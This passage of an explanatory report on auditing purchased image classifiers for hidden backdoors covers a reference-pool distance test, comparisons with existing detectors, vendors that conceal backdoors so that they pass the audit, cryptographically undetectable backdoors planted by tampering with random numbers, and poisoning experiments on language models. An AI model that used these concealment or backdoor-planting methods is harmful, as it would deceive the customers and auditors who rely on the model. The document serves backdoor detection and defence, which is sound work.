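The group chose the cosine distance of logits and the standard deviation, then compared the five collections of images. The table gives Youden's J for six pools of 28 models, each tested by leaving out one model at a time. The numbers 4 and 8 are the largest changes to a colour value, on a scale of 255, that adversarial training allowed.

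| Images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 4 | CIFAR-10, 8 | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, 4 | Imagenette, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

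In all six pools, the test images did at least as well as any other collection. This helps an authority with limited access, since it needs only the vendor's logits for images it already has. The training images did worse, perhaps because training pushes every model, clean or poisoned, towards the same answers on them.

The inverted images performed consistently but were never the best on their own. The group still recommends them because they work better against a vendor that deliberately makes its poisoned model resemble a clean one.

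Neither false accusations of honest vendors nor missed backdoors were consistently more common. With backdoors in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, only the random images gave a J below 1.00, with 0.79 under ordinary training and 0.86 under the stricter adversarial training.

### Why the authority orders adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, J with test images rose from 0.86 under ordinary training to 1.00 under adversarial training. The audit went from two mistakes in a pool of 28 to none. On Imagenette, J also rose from 0.86 to 1.00 at the milder setting, but it fell back to 0.86 at the stricter one. With random images, adversarial training made the audit worse on both datasets.

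These results alone are weak support for an order that requires so much more computation. The group also tried ModelDiff, an older way of measuring the distance between models, in the same audit, and it gave some further support. Its J on Imagenette rose from 0.29 under ordinary training to 0.79 at the milder setting and 0.64 at the stricter one. The rise from 0.29 to 0.79 means 25 correct verdicts instead of 18, which is harder to attribute to chance.

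In theory, adversarial training might make a poisoned model easier to detect, because it rules out many models that would otherwise fit the data. If the remaining models are much alike, honest vendors' models will cluster tightly and a poisoned one will stand out. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarially trained models for the same task learn nearly the same thing, whatever their architecture or random seed.

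Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this idea on models of several architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and two versions of ImageNet. They compared pairs of models trained on the same data with the same strength of adversarial training. As adversarial training became stronger, the two models in a pair chose the same class less often on ordinary photographs. The disagreement came mainly from the last layer, which produces the logits, and retraining that layer brought the models closer together.

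Inverted images gave the opposite result, with the models' answers becoming more alike as adversarial training became stronger. Klabunde and colleagues made each inverted image by altering a photograph of one class until its internal representation matched that of a photograph from another class.

The Szeged results do not follow this pattern. Adversarial training helped most with ordinary and adversarial test images, and made no difference with inverted images on CIFAR-10. The two studies are hard to compare, since the Szeged clean models share one architecture and the group uses inverted images for a different purpose. The audit also needs poisoned models to be far from the clean ones, so adversarial training could spread the clean models further apart and still help if it moved the poisoned ones even further away.

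Berta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theoretical explanation for their results. The case for ordering adversarial training is therefore empirical, and an authority that chose a new task would have to check it again. Before approaching any vendor, the authority could train one pool of reference models with adversarial training and one without, then compare the two values of J, although this would add to the cost.

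### Other networks and other data

The authority chooses the architecture and the data, so the audit does not have to work for every architecture and dataset. The group still tested it on three more architectures using CIFAR-10, with 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of each and no adversarial training. These were WideResNet, a larger variant of ResNet-18; ConvNeXt, a newer design of the same general kind; and ViT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

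| | WideResNet | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| Attack success rate | 92% | 84% | 78% |
| J, test images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| J, adversarial images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| J, inverted images | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| J, training images | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| J, random images | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The transformer was the least accurate classifier and the easiest to audit. Its perfect audit scores are encouraging because transformers are common, but this was a small network for tiny photographs, unlike the large models that vendors sell. The inverted images worked poorly on ConvNeXt, with a J of 0.21, or 17 correct verdicts out of 28.

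Changing the data caused more trouble. Imagewoof is a set of dog photographs sorted by breed, and the group built its face recogniser for 100 people from the VGGFace2 collection. All these models were ResNet-18 networks trained in the ordinary way.

| J by type of image | Imagewoof | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Inverted | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Training | 0.29 | 0.71 |
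| Random | 0.07 | −0.43 |

On faces, the training images gave the best result, 0.71, although they had been among the weaker collections on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The inverted images did hardly better than guessing, and the random images did worse than guessing, with 8 correct verdicts out of 28. The result for the random images is probably an artifact of leaving one model out at a time, because when the scores hold no information, removing a model can shift the threshold in the direction that makes the verdict on that model wrong.

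Berta and colleagues suggest that the inverted images failed on faces because these models had no adversarial training, and say that the question needs more study. Klabunde and colleagues' images give this some support. Their inverted images from ordinary models looked almost the same as the starting photograph, while those from adversarially trained models had recognisable parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

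The number of classes may matter too. With 100 people, the poisoned class accounts for one inverted image in 100 rather than one in ten, so even a large difference there has less effect on the standard deviation. In the earlier invented example, the standard deviation would fall from 0.18 to 0.06. The backdoor was also closer to the task, since a stranger's face resembles the other faces in the data more than fruit resembles horses.

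In response to these uneven results, the group points out that the authority can choose whichever images work best on its own pool. But the authority then needs a fresh set of models to find out how good its choice is.

### How far to trust the best figures

The same difficulty affects the results for the two main datasets. The group calculated J for all 100 distances on four pools of 28 models, then chose its formula and its way of combining based on the results. Some of the distances must have done well partly by luck. A distance with a true J of 0.86 would still classify all 28 models in a pool correctly about one time in eight, assuming that the verdicts were independent. With 100 distances, even closely related ones, a few perfect scores are to be expected.

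Leaving out one model at a time doesn't solve this. It keeps a model from influencing the threshold it is tested against, but every model in those four pools influenced the choice of distance. The group also arrived at the two-step inversion after trying many alternatives and set γ after preliminary experiments.

Luck is not the whole explanation, however, because many of the 100 distances reached a J of 1.00. Some of the later results also provide a partial check. The four pools used to choose the distance were the two with ordinary training, CIFAR-10 at the stricter adversarial setting and Imagenette at the milder one. With test images, the other two pools gave a J of 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and 0.86 for Imagenette. The three additional networks gave 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00.

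The method therefore seems to carry over to new networks and new strengths of training on familiar data. The J values of 0.43 for dogs and 0.50 for faces, with the same test images, are reason not to expect this on unfamiliar data. An authority that copied the CIFAR-10 order exactly could reasonably hope for few errors, though the uncertainty is large with only 28 models per pool. If it designed a new order, it would have to measure the error rates again, preferably on models it had not used to choose the distance.

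### Detectors without reference models

Berta and colleagues also ran several existing backdoor detectors on their models, and most did poorly. Most of those detectors were built for a harder situation, in which someone receives a finished model and cannot train others like it. They also make assumptions about the backdoor that do not hold for fruit in the "horse" class.

K-Arm, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, needs the model's weights and fewer than 20 clean images per class. It looks for a small patch that pushes ordinary images into the wrong class when pasted onto them. An altered image has the form

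(1 − M) · x + M · P,

where x is the original image, P the pattern and M a mask that determines where the pattern goes. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. With N classes there are N searches for a patch that works on every image and N(N − 1) for a patch that turns one particular class into another, so ten classes require 100 searches. K-Arm saves time by concentrating on the most promising ones.

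K-Arm did very well in TrojAI, a US government competition with thousands of models, where most backdoors used added patterns. In the Szeged tests, its J was 0.36 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and at or just below zero everywhere else. Shen and colleagues had explicitly excluded large triggers. In a fruit backdoor the whole image is the trigger, so there is no small patch to find.

DFTND, introduced in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), needs even less information: only the model's weights, and no images. It starts from random noise and searches for an input that strongly activates the network's internal neurons. The idea is that a trigger that works on any image must have created a shortcut to one class, which will show up even in noise. But a semantic backdoor works only on its own kind of image. DFTND classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean,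 with a highest score of 14.22 against a threshold of 100. The group kept the default threshold, so a lower one set with the reference pool might have worked better.

*SCALE-UP* (2023) describes a detector for people who can see only a model's predicted labels. It checks individual images instead of whole models. It multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same, because images that contain a trigger tend to keep their label. To use it well, the authority would need some images that contain a trigger among those it checks, but it has none. The group adapted the method by combining its scores over a collection of images. The group set the threshold on the same models that it then judged, an advantage it did not give its own method, but J still never exceeded 0.50.

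SODA was designed for semantic backdoors whose trigger is a rare feature within the task. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used examples such as green cars labelled as frogs. SODA slightly raises the value of each neuron in a late layer and records how the class scores change. If the pattern of changes for one class differs strongly from the others, it reports a backdoor in that class. It needs the model's weights and a small set of clean images.

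Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 14 poisoned and 7 clean models, and it classified all of them correctly. On the Szeged CIFAR-10 models, even with the best-performing recommended settings, its J was 0.07 with ordinary training, 0.14 with the milder adversarial training and 0.64 with the stricter kind. SODA searches for one class that stands out, so a vendor can defeat it by poisoning every class. When every class was poisoned, J was 0.14 for ordinary models and 0.21 for the stricter adversarial ones.

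*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, the false alarms that other detectors raise. A small natural feature, such as a bird's beak, can separate two similar classes, and a detector may mistake it for a planted trigger. *EX-RAY* compares the internal features that a suspected trigger activates with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets overlap heavily, it treats the trigger as natural. The method requires a few clean images of each class and a suspected trigger from another detector.

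Liu and colleagues report success with some triggers as large as whole objects, including backdoors in CIFAR-10 models that respond to features of different classes appearing together. But their method assumes that the backdoor turns one of the model's own classes into another, and fruit is not a class in CIFAR-10. The method's J on the Imagenette pools was between 0.00 and 0.21.

*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the only comparison in which both sides had the same information. It tests whether one model was built from another, for example by copying or compressing it. It pairs each normal image with an adversarial version and measures how much a model's output changes between the two. The list of these changes describes the model, and the cosine similarity of two models' lists measures how alike the models are. The method also works when the models have different classes,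 because it never compares their outputs directly. It was correct for 91.7 percent of 144 pairs in which one model derived from another.

The Szeged group used ModelDiff as the distance in its own audit, with the same reference pool and way of setting the threshold. The table compares the results. A dash means the group gave no figure.

| Method | What it uses | J on CIFAR-10 (ordinary, 4, 8) | J on Imagenette (ordinary, 4, 8) |
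|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | Weights, a few clean images | 0.36, 0.00, −0.07 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| DFTND | Weights only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | – |
| *SCALE-UP*, inverted images | Predicted labels, plus weights to make the images | 0.43, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.21, 0.14 |
| SODA | Weights, a small clean set | 0.07, 0.14, 0.64 | – |
| Ex-Ray, test images | Weights, a few clean images, a suspected trigger | – | 0.21, 0.07, 0.00 |
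| ModelDiff | Reference pool, the models' answers | 0.79, 1.00, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.79, 0.64 |
| Szeged distance, test images | Reference pool, logits | 0.86, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86, 1.00, 0.86 |

ModelDiff was built to detect copying, not backdoors, but with a reference pool it beat the specialised backdoor detectors in five of the six pools. The exception was Imagenette with ordinary training, where *SCALE-UP* reached 0.50 and ModelDiff 0.29. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having clean models to compare with. The choice of distance matters less on CIFAR-10, where ModelDiff came close to the group's own measure, than on Imagenette. One reason may be that ModelDiff records how far an answer moves but not towards which class, while a backdoor in one class moves answers in a particular direction.

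A detector with a low score in this table may still be good at finding the triggers it was made for, because the Szeged pools contain only semantic backdoors. A vendor could instead plant a backdoor that responds to a sticky note. Berta and colleagues suggest that the authority run pattern detectors alongside the distance test. Adding them would not require a second purchase.

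## What a vendor can still hide

The simulated vendor in these tests did not try to hide its backdoor. A real vendor could read about the audit and prepare for it, so Berta and colleagues also tried their method on a vendor that knows exactly how the authority will measure the delivered model. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. How much their proofs matter for a test purchase depends on the kind of model the authority orders and what the vendor wants the backdoor to do.

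### A vendor that knows the test

A vendor that knows the test can train a poisoned model to imitate a clean one. In the harder of its two tests of pool size, the group audited a mixed set of 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models, all with the milder adversarial training. Ten of the poisoned models had ordinary backdoors and 15 had backdoors concealed this way. The authority's pool of 180 models also contained both kinds of backdoor, and the figures for pools of 28 are averages over 500 random draws from it. The table compares J on this mixed set with J for the earlier Imagenette pool, which contained no concealed backdoors.

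| Images | No concealment, pool of 28 | Mixed set, pool of 28 | Mixed set, pool of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Test | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

With the large pool, the inverted images gave 43 correct verdicts out of 50, and the test images gave 37. Detectors that use no reference models performed about as well as guessing. K-Arm had a J of 0.00, and Ex-Ray had −0.04 or 0.08, depending on which images it used.

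Even the result for inverted images probably overstates how well the audit finds concealed backdoors, because ten of the 25 poisoned models had ordinary backdoors. The group reports only the combined J. If all seven mistakes were missed concealed backdoors, the audit caught 8 of the 15 concealed backdoors.

The ranking of the images changes because a vendor can most easily imitate a clean model on ordinary photographs. The backdoor doesn't need these photographs, so a careful vendor can remove the logit shifts on them that would reveal a careless vendor's backdoor. The model can't respond to fruit as a clean model would without losing the backdoor, and inversion tends to produce pictures that resemble the fruit.

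An authority without the weights can only use the test images, which work very well against a careless vendor but poorly against a careful one. An authority with the weights can use either test, but it doesn't know which sort of vendor it is dealing with. It could run both tests and fail any model that exceeds either threshold. This would catch more backdoors but also produce more false accusations, and the group reports no results for the combination.

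The authority does not seem to need to guess accurately how hard the vendor is trying to hide. The group tested many cases in which the vendor used a different degree of concealment from the one the authority had prepared for, and J was low in only a few. With inverted images, a reference pool of only ordinary backdoors still gave a usable threshold for detecting concealed ones.

### The price of concealment

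The more closely a poisoned model resembles a clean one, the less reliably its backdoor works. Some of the group's models resembled clean ones so closely that the backdoor hardly worked, and the group excluded models with an attack success rate below 25 percent from the mixed set. When the concealment was strongest, the inverted images for "horse" also looked less like fruit, though they were still clearly better for detecting backdoors than the other collections.

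How reassuring this is depends on what the backdoor is for. If a face-recognising door lock admits a stranger on one attempt in four, and the attempts are independent, he has about a two in three chance of getting in within four attempts. A 25 percent success rate is much less useful to someone who has to get in on the first attempt, in front of a guard.

Berta and colleagues call their imitation a best effort and can't rule out a better one. More experiments would not rule one out either, because each would test only one more way of hiding.

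### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers approach the question by asking what any test could achieve. They rate a test by its advantage:

advantage = Pr(it flags a backdoored model) − Pr(it flags an honest model).

A test's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is Youden's J. A backdoor is undetectable if J stays close to 0 whatever test the customer uses.

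Undetectability must be proved against a specified class of tests. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from MIT, Choi and Wu (2026) define computational undetectability to mean that every polynomial-time test has at most a negligible advantage. A polynomial-time test has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, which is the usual definition of an efficient algorithm. A negligible quantity shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The guarantee can hold against black-box tests or white-box tests, which in this definition have access to the training data as well as the weights.

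Statistical undetectability also covers tests with unlimited computing power. If p is the probability density of honest models and q that of backdoored ones, the total variation distance between them is

½ ∫ |p(θ) − q(θ)| dθ.

This number is the highest J that any test of one delivered model can reach, however long the test runs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a vendor that keeps a secret key can use it to change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. In their example, a loan applicant changes the last digits of the loan amount.

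"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a vendor can add a backdoor to any model such that a person who can only query the original and altered models can't find, in any reasonable time, an input on which they differ. Seeing some of the inputs the vendor has altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The white-box result is far narrower. It covers models based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units, both much simpler than a modern image classifier. The vendor runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for single-hidden-layer networks assumes that it is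 hard to find a faint pattern in high-dimensional random data.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers, and their guarantee is statistical. The vendor again changes only how it draws some random numbers. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses the input, turning n numbers into a smaller number, m.
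- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cannot cause very large changes in the output, and the reverse also holds.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as colour values are.

Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture slides, adds that the theorem sets no hard limit on depth.

### What the theorems mean for a test purchase

The authority cannot get around these results by using the reference pool. Training 28 models and measuring distances takes a lot of computation, but it is still an efficient algorithm in the cryptographers' sense, so the theorems apply to the Szeged audit and to every other practical test.

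This matters most for an authority with black-box access. If it can't find any input on which the backdoored model and its clean original differ, every set of images it tries will give the two models the same distance to the reference pool, and J will be 0. Adversarial training doesn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a vendor could start from a classifier that resists all small changes and deliver one that no efficient test can tell apart from it, although the key holder can fool the delivered classifier on every input.

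Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the customer in the black-box result as a company without its own experts, which hands over its data, lets the vendor design the network and checks only whether the network performs well. In a test purchase, by contrast, the authority dictates the design and may receive the weights. Choi and Wu note that someone who could read the weights might find this backdoor's mechanism directly.

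To hide a backdoor from an authority that has the weights, a vendor would need one of the white-box results, but the models in the Szeged experiments do not meet their conditions. ResNet-18 has too many layers to be either of the two types of model that Goldwasser and colleagues cover. It also fails the first condition of the 2026 theorem, because training changes its first layer along with all the others. It probably fails the second as well, because its units turn every negative number into zero and so can make different inputs identical. An authority that writes its own recipe can deliberately avoid meeting the theorems' conditions. A vendor might still be able to hide a backdoor in such a model, but these proofs do not show how.

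The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much the first layer compresses the input. Bogdanov and colleagues limit the advantage of any test to roughly √(m/n) and describe an efficient test that comes close to that limit. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If the first layer reduced them to 31 numbers, the limit on J would be about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If it reduced them only to 768, the limit would be about 0.5, and an authority might well notice something. These are rough figures from a formula meant for very large networks, but they suggest that the guarantee is strong only when the first layer discards most of the detail in the input.

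With the 2026 backdoor, the key holder can take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. This is the reverse of the loan example, where a tiny change to the input produces a different answer. In the paper's example, which uses a public collection of clothing images, the network placed a picture of an ankle boot and a heavily altered version of it closer together than pictures of two ordinary boots. Someone could use this to make an image-comparison system report a false match, but it would not directly let a vendor turn a refusal into an approval.

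Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much the key helps its holder. They define a backdoor's strength by comparing how closely an outsider without the key can make the outputs for two inputs match with how closely the key holder can. A strength above 1 means the key holder can get a closer match than any efficient outsider. One of the two white-box constructions of 2022, the one for random Fourier features, has a strength below 1, so an outsider could get a closer match without the key than the vendor could with it. The proof that nobody can detect that backdoor still stands. In the 2026 theorem, the proven strength grows exponentially with n/m. It is enormous when 3,072 values are reduced to 31 numbers, but with 768 values the formula no longer guarantees a strength above 1.

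Other researchers have tried to extend these results to more realistic models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that backdoors in standard image classifiers can be computationally undetectable. However, their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise, so it doesn't show that the backdoored model would pass for an honestly trained one. Another extension covers language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest models in that work have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which an ordinary training recipe would not include.

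None of these is a semantic backdoor, which ordinary inputs can activate without a key. Fruit activates the Szeged backdoor, and a stranger could activate one in a door lock with only his face. A cryptographic backdoor gives the vendor secrecy but lacks the convenience that makes a semantic backdoor dangerous. Someone has to calculate each input with the key and then get it into the model exactly, which is easy with a loan application but much harder with a camera.

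### Backdoors planted through the data

The fruit backdoor enters the model through poisoned training data, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor planted this way can't have cryptographic protection. Suppose a rule V gives V(x) = 1 for the inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. In the Szeged example, V asks whether a picture shows fruit. The vendor trains on examples labelled according to V. If the backdoor works, the finished model is itself a classifier for V. Write h(x) = 1 when the backdoor responds to x and 0 when it doesn't. Then

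Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0],

where ε₁ is the share of fruit pictures on which the backdoor fails and ε₀ the share of other pictures on which it responds by mistake. Both are small in a working backdoor, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The vendor could choose a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples, but then its own model couldn't learn it either.

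Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single position. After training on 10,000 examples that should activate the backdoor, the attacker's models followed this rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models recovered it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. A second rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights. Both sides stayed at about 0.50 on this rule, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Attacker and defender also performed about equally well on three published text backdoors, which respond to sentence structure, writing style and word patterns.

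The argument is about recovering the backdoor's rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. To recover the rule, the defender needs the model's weights and labelled examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. An authority that already had such examples, such as pictures of fruit marked as triggers, would not need an audit. Sometimes a defender can get them from the model itself. In one experiment, the backdoor responded only when several secret phrases appeared together. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely inputs and then watched how the model reacted. This produced good enough examples to recover the rule when there were up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed when there were ten.

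*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) explains why Kaneko's argument and the undetectability theorems do not contradict each other. The theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights, while Kaneko assumes one who has to train on poisoned data. Kaneko's result does not cover tampering with the random numbers, writing weights directly or relying on an outside service while the model runs. A vendor that fills a test purchase controls the whole training run, so it can use any of these methods. Kaneko's argument therefore limits what a vendor can do with fruit pictures, but the authority can't conclude from it that the vendor used nothing else. Khilar's own weight-reading test fails against an attacker who knows the test.

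For semantic backdoors, though, the argument is encouraging. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a vendor who relied on poisoned data would probably fail to make its backdoor undetectable to someone with the weights. The J of 0.72 on the mixed set measures how one method performed against one way of hiding. No theorem discussed here rules out a higher score, and a better search for unusual inputs could achieve one.

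### Taking the random choices away from the vendor

A customer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. In one method that Vafa describes, the customer runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer, so that a delicately calculated change no longer decides the result. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the customer knows roughly how large the vendor's changes are. A vendor that knows how much the customer will alter the copies can prepare a backdoor that survives the method. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor. Even when these methods protect the customer, the authority cannot tell from them whether the vendor cheated.

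In the white-box theorems, the vendor's power comes from choosing the random numbers, which suggests that auditors would do better to focus on that choice. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* presents a related result, in which an attacker with a secret key can also beat any efficient defender. The speaker similarly suggests that a defender who could see how the model was constructed might avoid the problem.

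An authority cannot rule out a backdoor by asking the vendor to reveal its random numbers after training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their white-box backdoors remain undetectable even then, because no efficient test can distinguish the doctored numbers from honestly generated ones. The authority needs to know where the numbers came from, and their paper describes three ways to arrange this.

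The simplest option is for the customer to supply the random numbers with the order. The vendor can also draw the numbers itself and prove that it drew them fairly. The last option is for several parties to draw them jointly. Each party might pick a secret number and commit to it cryptographically, so that it can't change the number later. After all have committed, they reveal their numbers and use the last digits of the sum as the seed. If at least one party picked at random, the others can't steer the result.

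Only the first of these fits easily into a covert purchase, because a seed is an ordinary setting in training software and a recipe can specify one without looking odd. A customer who asked for a proof or a joint draw would stand out, unless a regulator made such a request a standard term of every contract.

A vendor can ignore the specified seed and keep control of the random numbers by starting from weights of its own choosing. A rerun with the specified seed won't expose this, because even an honest vendor's trained weights would differ from the rerun's.

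The check is easy if the random numbers survive in the finished model, as they do in the models in the white-box theorems, because training never changes their random layer. The authority could generate that layer itself, send it with the order, and compare it with the layer in the delivered model to see whether the vendor had substituted its own. In a ResNet-18, training overwrites all the starting weights, so the authority would need evidence from the training run, such as a record from which it could recompute the first few steps.

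A vendor that demonstrably used the authority's seed could still add fruit to the "horse" class, or alter the weights after training. To rule this out, it would have to prove that it carried out the whole computation correctly on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. They consider it a more serious limitation that this approach suits a vendor that only supplies computing power and follows a fixed algorithm. If customers pay the vendor for its expertise, and it chooses how to train the model, there is no agreed computation for it to prove it carried out.

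## How many purchases are needed, and what a positive result proves

When a delivered model scores above the threshold, the authority has to decide whether to accuse the vendor, buy again or take no further action. The decision depends on how common poisoning is as well as on the audit's error rates, because both affect how likely it is that the model is poisoned.

### The rate of positive results

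Suppose a vendor poisons a share p of its jobs. A test purchase gives a positive result if the vendor poisoned the model and the audit noticed, or if the model is clean and the audit made a mistake. With T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate,

rate of positive results = pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F) = F + pJ.

The last step uses Youden's J, which equals T − F. An honest vendor gets positive results at rate F, and each percentage point of poisoning raises that rate by only J percentage points.

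Epidemiologists use the same equation to correct surveys made with imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, solve it for p:

p = (rate of positive results − F) / J.

In one example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test detects 94.1 percent of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 96.9 percent of uninfected women, so the corrected estimate of the infection rate is 2.4 percent, and more than half of the positive results were probably false.

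For a test purchase, p is the share of poisoned jobs among orders like the authority's. This share can be zero if the vendor picks its victims by name.

### What one positive result is worth

In a hypothetical example, the audit has a true positive rate of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.14, so J is 0.72, the best value in the Szeged test that included concealed backdoors. One vendor in 100 poisons every job, and the others poison none.

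If the authority bought one model from each of 10,000 such vendors, 86 of the 100 dishonest vendors would get a positive result, but so would 1,386 of the 9,900 honest ones. A positive result would be right in 86 cases out of 1,472, or about 6 percent. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula. If π is the share of vendors that poison, then

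chance that a positive result is right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

If one vendor in ten poisoned its jobs, the chance would be 41 percent. The authority has to guess π, and a wrong guess can matter more than a moderate improvement in the audit.

A single positive result is still useful for deciding where to buy next. It raises the chance that the vendor is dishonest from 1 percent to 6 percent, while a negative result lowers it to about 1 in 600.

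### Ten purchases from one vendor

Suppose the authority buys ten models from each vendor and flags a vendor that gets at least five positive results. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging an honest vendor is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.14ᵏ · 0.86¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k purchases out of ten. This comes to about 0.7 percent. A vendor that poisons every job is flagged 99.9 percent of the time.

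Even so, if one vendor in 100 is dishonest, only 58 percent of the flagged vendors would be dishonest, because honest vendors are far more numerous and some are wrongly flagged. Requiring six positive results raises that share to 91 percent, and the authority still catches more than 99 percent of the vendors that poison every job.

Buying ten models from each of 100 vendors would take 1,000 orders. The authority could instead buy one model from each and place nine more orders only where the first result was positive. This would take about 230 orders on average and, with the five-in-ten rule, flag about 0.4 percent of honest vendors. But 14 percent of the dishonest vendors would pass the first round and go undetected.

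### Vendors that poison only some jobs

A vendor that poisons one job in ten is much harder to catch. Its rate of positive results is 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.212, not far above an honest vendor's 0.14, so the five-in-ten rule would flag it only about 4 percent of the time.

To tell the two rates apart, the authority needs a larger sample. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest vendor and require an 80 percent chance of flagging the dishonest one. Writing r for the dishonest vendor's rate of positive results, the usual approximation for the number of purchases is

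n = [ (1.645 √(F(1 − F)) + 0.84 √(r(1 − r))) / (pJ) ]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 and 80 percent. For this vendor, n is about 160. In 160 purchases, an honest vendor would average about 22 positive results and the dishonest one about 34.

| Share of jobs poisoned | Rate of positive results | Purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 10 |
| 25% | 32% | about 30 |
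| 10% | 21% | about 160 |
| 5% | 18% | about 610 |
| 1% | 15% | about 14,600 |

Halving the share of poisoned jobs roughly quadruples the number of purchases needed, because the formula divides by the square of that share. Covert purchases can therefore expose a vendor that poisons jobs routinely, but are unlikely to expose one that poisons 1 job in 100.

A more accurate audit needs far fewer purchases. If both error rates fell from 14 to 7 percent, J would be 0.86, and about 70 purchases would be enough to catch a vendor that poisons one job in ten. Even a perfect audit would need 16, because it could catch the vendor only if at least one of the authority's orders happened to be poisoned.

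### How well the authority knows its error rates

These calculations treat the error rates as known, but the authority has to estimate them from its reference pool. Suppose the audit correctly clears all 14 clean models. The false positive rate might seem to be zero, but a higher rate could have produced the same result by luck. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which 14 correct verdicts in a row would happen only one time in 20:

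(1 − F)¹⁴ = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19.

An authority that assumed the false-positive rate was zero would treat any positive result as conclusive. If the rate were really 19 percent, an honest vendor would have an 88 percent chance of at least one positive result in ten purchases.

Berta and colleagues give a lower bound of 0.80 for a perfect J on 28 models, which combines both kinds of error. If there were no missed backdoors, a J of 0.80 would mean a false positive rate of 20 percent, so a perfect score on 28 models doesn't rule out frequent false accusations. With 26 of the 28 verdicts correct, J is 0.86 and its lower bound is 0.58. If the true value were 0.58 and the two kinds of error were equally common, the authority would need about 320 purchases instead of 70 to catch a vendor that poisons one job in ten.

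The authority would need to test 59 clean models without a false positive to bring the upper bound on the false positive rate below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 percent. The Szeged experiments suggest that a small pool may be enough to choose a good threshold, but the authority would need a larger one to estimate how often using that threshold would lead to accusations against honest vendors.

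The same problem affects estimates of how much a vendor poisons. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate when the error rates are themselves estimates. In the terms of the audit, with n purchases, m poisoned reference models and k clean ones, it is

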